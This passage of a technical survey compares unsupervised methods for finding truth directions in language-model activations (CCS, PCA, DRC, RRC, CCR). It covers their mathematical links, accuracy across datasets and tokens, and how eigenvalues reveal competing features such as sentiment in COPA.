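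DRC turned out to be closely related to an earlier method. In their 2024 paper, Schouten and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent reflection (CCR), which looks for a flat boundary that acts as a mirror between the two texts. Reflecting the "no" activation in the boundary should give the "yes" activation. If z⁻ has the score Y, its reflection is z⁻ − 2Yθ, and the squared distance from z⁺ to this point is

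‖z⁺ − z⁻ + 2Yθ‖² = ‖z⁺ − z⁻‖² + 4XY

The first part doesn't depend on θ, so the best mirror is the direction with the lowest average XY, which is the direction DRC chooses. CCR itself uses the unsquared distance and has to be trained by gradient descent. Schouten and colleagues found that CCR converged more reliably than CCS and otherwise behaved similarly.

Schouten and Bloem had a further aim that they didn't achieve. The best direction for telling true from false can differ from the best direction for changing a model's answer, as in Marks and Tegmark's comparison of logistic regression with the difference in means. Schouten and Bloem hoped to find the first by making X + Y as small as possible relative to the scores, and the second by making X − Y as large as possible. But

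Σ(X + Y)² − Σ(X² + Y²) = 2ΣXY

is just DRC with its sign reversed. Both problems have the same eigenvectors in opposite order, so they can't yield different directions. The same is true of RRC.

### How much accuracy they recover

The table averages the accuracies, in percent, over the nine datasets.

| Token | CCS, median run | PCA | DRC | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 84.0 | 82.2 | 83.0 | 82.1 |
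| Period | 83.6 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 83.7 |

On the three datasets where PCA failed, DRC reached 93%, 99% and 93%, and RRC reached 94%, 99% and 93%. These match or slightly exceed the CCS medians. Where CCS depended heavily on its starting point, both methods scored between its worst and best runs. DRC and RRC differ mainly on SNLI at the answer token, where DRC reached 82% and RRC 73%, against a median of 86% for CCS.

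PCA was up to 47 points behind CCS, even though every method used the same pairs, normalisation and layer at a given token. Having contrast pairs is therefore not always enough for PCA to work well. Emmons had argued only that PCA was nearly as good as CCS on the original data, which remains true, but his advice to start with PCA now needs a warning that its performance can depend on the token.

The loss that Burns and colleagues designed is still unnecessary on this evidence. One eigenvalue calculation on the same pairs reaches the same accuracy without probabilities, a sigmoid or repeated runs. This fits the view that the pairs supply the information and several methods can extract it.

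It doesn't fit the stronger view that consistency contributes nothing. DRC consists entirely of the term that rewards opposite scores, and it can also be written as

½[Σ(X − Y)² − Σ(X + Y)²]

PCA maximises Σ(X − Y)² without subtracting Σ(X + Y)², and at the period token it picked the wrong direction on three datasets. In those cases, it seems necessary to use an objective that relates the two scores by more than the distance between them.

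Fry and colleagues' 2023 results show the same pattern as at the period token, but on a different model. Besides PCA and the midpoint-displacement loss, they tested two losses based only on the size of the pair differences and how much that size varied. For Amazon reviews on the decoder of UnifiedQA, where PCA trailed CCS by 17 points, these two losses did even worse than PCA, at 60.5% and 59.0%, although the researchers used labels to tune them. Only CCS and the midpoint-displacement loss, which also take the sum of the scores into account, did well.

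The VINC-S results suggest the opposite. VINC's negative covariance term made probes worse on average, while its variance term helped. At the layer chosen by EleutherAI's selection rule, every combination that included variance worked well. Without paraphrases, DRC keeps only the negative covariance term.

Differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. EleutherAI read the answer token, where Schouten and Bloem also found that relying on variance did little harm. EleutherAI also tested transfer from Alice's questions to Bob's on fine-tuned models, while Schouten and Bloem tested ordinary accuracy on an unmodified model. High variance may be a useful guide to truth at one token but misleading at another. Neither experiment supports a fixed rule for how much weight to give variance.

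### What the eigenvalues reveal about the pairs

DRC produces a full list of directions with an eigenvalue for each, and the list is informative even when the top direction is wrong. If the two texts of each pair differ in a single respect, one eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as it was on Amazon reviews. On SNLI the eigenvalues decreased gradually, and in general they were most spread out on the datasets where CCS varied most between starts. Calculating them requires no labels, so a researcher can use them to check a dataset for several competing features before trusting a probe trained on it.

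COPA was the most informative case. Each question describes an event and asks which of two choices is the more likely cause or effect. The two texts in each pair end in "choice 1" and "choice 2". None of the methods did much better than chance in a typical run, but a few CCS runs at the answer token reached about 68% accuracy, so the activations contained some information about the correct choice. Two eigenvalues were much larger than the rest.

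Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores along the top direction and found that it tracked whether the chosen event was bad or good.

| Event | Worse choice and its score | Better choice and its score |
|---|---|---|
| A host served dinner | The guests went hungry: 3.2 | The guests were gracious: −2.3 |
| A man cut in line | I confronted him: 2.3 | I smiled at him: −2.9 |
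| A shirt shrank | I poured bleach on it: 1.7 | I put it in the dryer: −2.2 |
| The smoke alarm went off | I burnt my dinner: 3.1 | I lit a candle: −2.2 |

The common-sense answer is the less pleasant choice for the queue and the smoke alarm and the more pleasant one for the dinner and the shirt, so a probe that follows sentiment would get two of these four questions right. Where the two choices were about equally pleasant, the scores were near zero. For a driver who pushed the gas pedal, "the car accelerated" scored 0.04 and "the car door opened" scored 0.33.

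The texts meet the usual definition of a contrast pair because they differ only in the number of the choice. But changing the number also changes which event the text endorses, and one event is often nastier than the other, so sentiment often flips within the pair along with truth. Farquhar and colleagues created this kind of competing feature on purpose by adding words, whereas this one was already present in an ordinary dataset from the original CCS paper.

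The second DRC direction predicted the correct choice with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run. PCA's second component reached 71%, so finding the direction didn't require DRC. DRC did give a reason to look at two directions, since two of its eigenvalues were large. A person still had to read the examples to recognise sentiment, and Schouten and Bloem used labels to confirm that the second direction tracked truth.

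The eigenvalues can't reveal every bad dataset, because they show how many contrasting features there are but not what those features are. If a single unwanted feature were much stronger than the rest, as the added word may have been on Chinchilla, one eigenvalue would stand out and the pairs would look clean.

Researchers can also use DRC to separate several features deliberately. For each city, Schouten and Bloem took four statements that affirmed or denied that it was in the right country or a wrong one. They formed all six pairs from each set of four and applied DRC to the pairs together. On cities kept out of training, the top direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by whether they would be true without "not", and the third by whether they were negated. The first two resemble t_G and t_P, the truth directions that Bürger and colleagues had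 described. Schouten and Bloem stress that the three directions are perpendicular, but this is little evidence of how the model arranges the features, because the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen to be perpendicular.

### More context and newer models

In a 2024 paper, Schouten and colleagues also tested how much the text matters to an unsupervised method. They trained CCR on Llama-2-7b with and without the premises that bear on each claim. The table gives the accuracy in percent at each probe's best layer.

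| Dataset | Probe | Trained without premises | Trained with premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | CCR | 63 | 87 |
| EntailmentBank | Logistic regression on pairs | 93 | 96 |
| SNLI | CCR | 63 | 88 |
| SNLI | Logistic regression on pairs | 84 | 94 |

Adding the premises to the training texts raised CCR's accuracy by 24 or 25 points and logistic regression's by 3 or 10. CCR has almost the same objective as DRC, so a method that handles the period token well can still fail when the text gives the model too little basis for distinguishing true from false. This is clearest in SNLI, where the claims describe a picture that the model isn't given, so there is hardly any truth for a probe to find without a premise.

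As of October 2026, no one seems to have replicated the comparison between the two tokens. The closest follow-up is the study by Canavan and colleagues, in which CCS and PCA succeeded and failed on the same datasets. They tested Llama 3.1 models from 2024 but read the activations only at the answer token, the appended "Yes" or "No", where Schouten and Bloem also found that the two methods gave similar results. They also chose the layer where CCS did best on unmodified maths problems, which if anything favours CCS.

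*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) tries to detect whether a model is relying on memory or on a supplied document. On each of three models, a mean-difference direction found with labels did better than the first principal component, by 0.024 to 0.144 in AUROC. The largest gain was on Mistral-7B, where the direction of greatest variance matched the intended feature poorly. PCA's weakness is therefore not specific to truth, but a comparison with a supervised method can't show whether CCS or DRC would have avoided that weakness.

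CCS also still depends on its random start. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), 70 of 100 CCS runs reached at least 90% accuracy on general factual questions with no preceding conversation. After longer conversations, even these successful probes often did worse than chance on the same kind of question. A closed-form method would remove the variation between runs, but the activations would still change with the context.

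*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) uses the initials CCS for an unrelated method, contrastive covariance steering. Like DRC, this method subtracts one measure of variation from another and solves for eigenvectors, but it compares labelled classes of text and changes a model's output, so its results are irrelevant to contrast-consistent search.
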